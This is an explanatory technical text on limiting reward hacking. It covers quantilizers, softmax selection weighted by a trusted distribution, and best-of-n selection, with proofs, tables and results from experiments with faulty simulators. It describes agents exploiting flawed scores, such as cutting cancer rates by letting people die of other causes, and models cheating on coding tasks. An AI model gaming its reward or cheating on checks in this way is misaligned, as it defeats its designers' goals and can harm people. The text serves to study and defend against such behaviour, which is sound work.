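Randomness can also restrain an agent whose scores are unreliable. Jessica Taylor proposed a method for this, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The designer supplies a trusted probability distribution D over plans, such as how often people choose each plan in the same situation. The agent keeps the highest-scoring plans that together make up a fraction q of D's probability, then picks one of them at random in proportion to D.

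MIRI's *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates. Making people die of something else first would reduce them and might get the highest score, but people almost never choose such a plan, so a quantilizer would rarely pick it either.

Suppose each plan a has a harm h(a), which is zero or more and which the score leaves out. The expected harm is then at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing a plan straight from D:

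1. A plan in the top fraction has probability D(a)/q, because the agent scales up the probabilities of the plans it keeps so that they add to 1. A plan on the boundary gets less, and all other plans get zero. So no plan has a probability above D(a)/q.
2. The expected harm is the sum over all plans of probability times harm. It is therefore at most the sum of D(a) × h(a)/q.
3. This sum is the expected harm under D, divided by q.

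With q at 0.1, the agent picks from the top 10%, and the expected harm is at most ten times that of D. If every disastrous plan has a perfect score, a greedy agent would choose one every time. But if people choose such a plan once in a million decisions, the quantilizer still does so at most once in 100,000.

The proof does not assume that the designer knows which plans are harmful. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other method offers a better guarantee under these conditions. If the designer knows only the average harm under D, in the worst case all the harm lies in the plan whose probability the agent has multiplied the most relative to D. The designer therefore has to limit how much the agent can multiply any plan's probability. If the limit is 1/q, the agent gets the highest average score by multiplying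 the probabilities of the best-scoring plans by the full 1/q, which is what a quantilizer does.

A smaller q raises the average score but weakens the bound on harm. Suppose scores under D are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and hidden harm averages 0.001 on the same scale.

| q | Average score | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying D) | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
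| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 | about 0 |

The best q here is about 0.045, but finding it requires knowing the average harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q may appear to keep improving performance until the agent suddenly fails. In the table, the score in the second column keeps rising while the guarantee falls to nothing.

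A related method needs no human behaviour to copy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that observes a false reward in some situations. The agent visits every situation, then settles in one it picks at random from those with a high observed reward. If 1% of situations are corrupt and the agent picks from the 10% with an observed reward of at least 0.9, at most a tenth of its candidates are corrupt. Its expected true reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. An agent that always settles where the observed reward is highest could get a true reward of zero.

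### Softmax choice with a trusted distribution

Ordinary softmax choice offers much less protection. It starts from equal weights for all plans, so a loophole with the highest score is always the likeliest choice. A designer can instead multiply each plan's softmax weight by its trusted probability:

P(a) is proportional to D(a) × exp(score/T)

This rule gives the best trade-off between a high average score and closeness to D, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike a quantilizer, it puts no fixed limit on how much a high score can raise a plan's probability.

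Suppose normal plans score between 0 and 1, and a loophole with a trusted probability of one in a million scores 10. At a temperature of 0.5, the loophole's exponential factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, compared with at most 7.4 for any normal plan. The agent picks the loophole more than 98% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it at most once in 100,000 decisions, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

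### Best-of-n selection and softer versions

Best-of-n selection draws n answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the original model could have produced every answer returned, and that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its original probability and the number of draws. An answer has to be among the n draws to win, so its probability can rise at most n-fold. Best-of-10 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q at 0.1, but the quantilizer picks higher-scoring plans on average, at the 95th percentile of scores compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

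More draws loosen the limit and worsen the winner's curse, because the winner is chosen from more scores that may contain errors. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of draws. A model proposed between 1 and 75 short movements for a simulated robot arm. A second simulator, into which the researchers had deliberately put errors, predicted the result of each movement and scored it for progress and safety.

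Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced safety violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. When the second simulator was accurate, the same increase brought safe completion to 49.8% and violations down to 4.5%. More search thus helped overall, but some tasks went badly. In one task that involved handing over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, though each figure comes from ten episodes.

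Filtering out movements that look unsafe doesn't solve the problem. In one test, Khattar and colleagues allowed only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. Decisions that led to an unsafe movement still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, because the larger set contained more dangerous movements that looked safe.

Soft best-of-n draws the same n candidates but picks one by softmax. With 75 candidates, the best softness setting for each of the three kinds of simulator error raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%, from 47.8% to 52.2%, and from 44.5% to 45.8%. These gains are modest and uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so differences of around three points could easily be due to chance, and no single setting was best throughout.

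In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show how to tune the softness of selection. They prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. If the reward rises and then falls, the designer can look for the peak. In one experiment, they made the score misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more draws, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

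The tuning requires true scores for a sample of answers, which may be hard to get for the rare, extreme answers that matter most. Drawing more answers also weakens the protection from soft selection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that soft selection approaches softmax choice weighted by the original model as the number of draws, n, grows. With enough draws, a loophole with an extreme score can therefore dominate the selection, as in the example above.

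Other researchers correct the scores instead. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty that grows as answers become more unusual, which is a novelty bonus with the sign reversed. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge selection methods by how often their answers win pairwise comparisons. They prove that some earlier alternatives to best-of-n are suboptimal by this standard, and propose a variant that provably removes reward hacking while keeping the best performance.

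### Where the quantilizer's bound is weak

The bound depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If people cause a disaster in one decision in a thousand, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 may cause one in a hundred. In *Countdown-Code*, 1.2% of the o4-mini solutions cheated, so a quantilizer with the same q that used them as its trusted distribution could cheat up to 12% of the time.

Small risks also add up over repeated decisions, as they do with score noise. They grow much faster if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. If each of ten steps can be up to ten times as likely as under D, a harmful sequence can be up to ten billion times as likely. The agent therefore has to rank and draw whole plans. The trusted distribution also has to stay fixed. If the agent's choices became the new trusted distribution after each round, the limit would rise from 10 to 1,000 in three rounds.

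The guarantee also assumes that the score mainly errs by being too high. Carey shows that a quantilizer has no guarantee if the true value can exceed the score without limit. If the score can overstate the value by only a limited amount, either copying D or taking the highest-scoring plan gives a better guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real goal was to travel and stay upright. In all three tasks, quantilizers that imitated the best-scoring human demonstrations did better on the real goal than agents trained to maximise the misleading reward. But imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the tasks, including a pinball game, the only task in which the theory gave a guarantee. Learned imitation is only approximate, so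 the agents did not follow the exact distributions that the proof assumes.

Finally, a quantilizer restrains good new plans as much as bad ones. If an excellent plan has a trusted probability of one in a million, the agent with q at 0.1 waits at least 100,000 decisions on average before trying it, however high its score. If the trusted probability is zero, the agent never tries it. Score noise and novelty bonuses are meant to prevent this neglect, but a quantilizer can't distinguish a good plan that people have overlooked from one that exploits an unknown flaw in the score. People can examine a promising plan and add it to the trusted distribution. If they gave it a probability of 1%, the agent could choose it up to 10% of the time, and how safe that was would depend on how well they had examined it.
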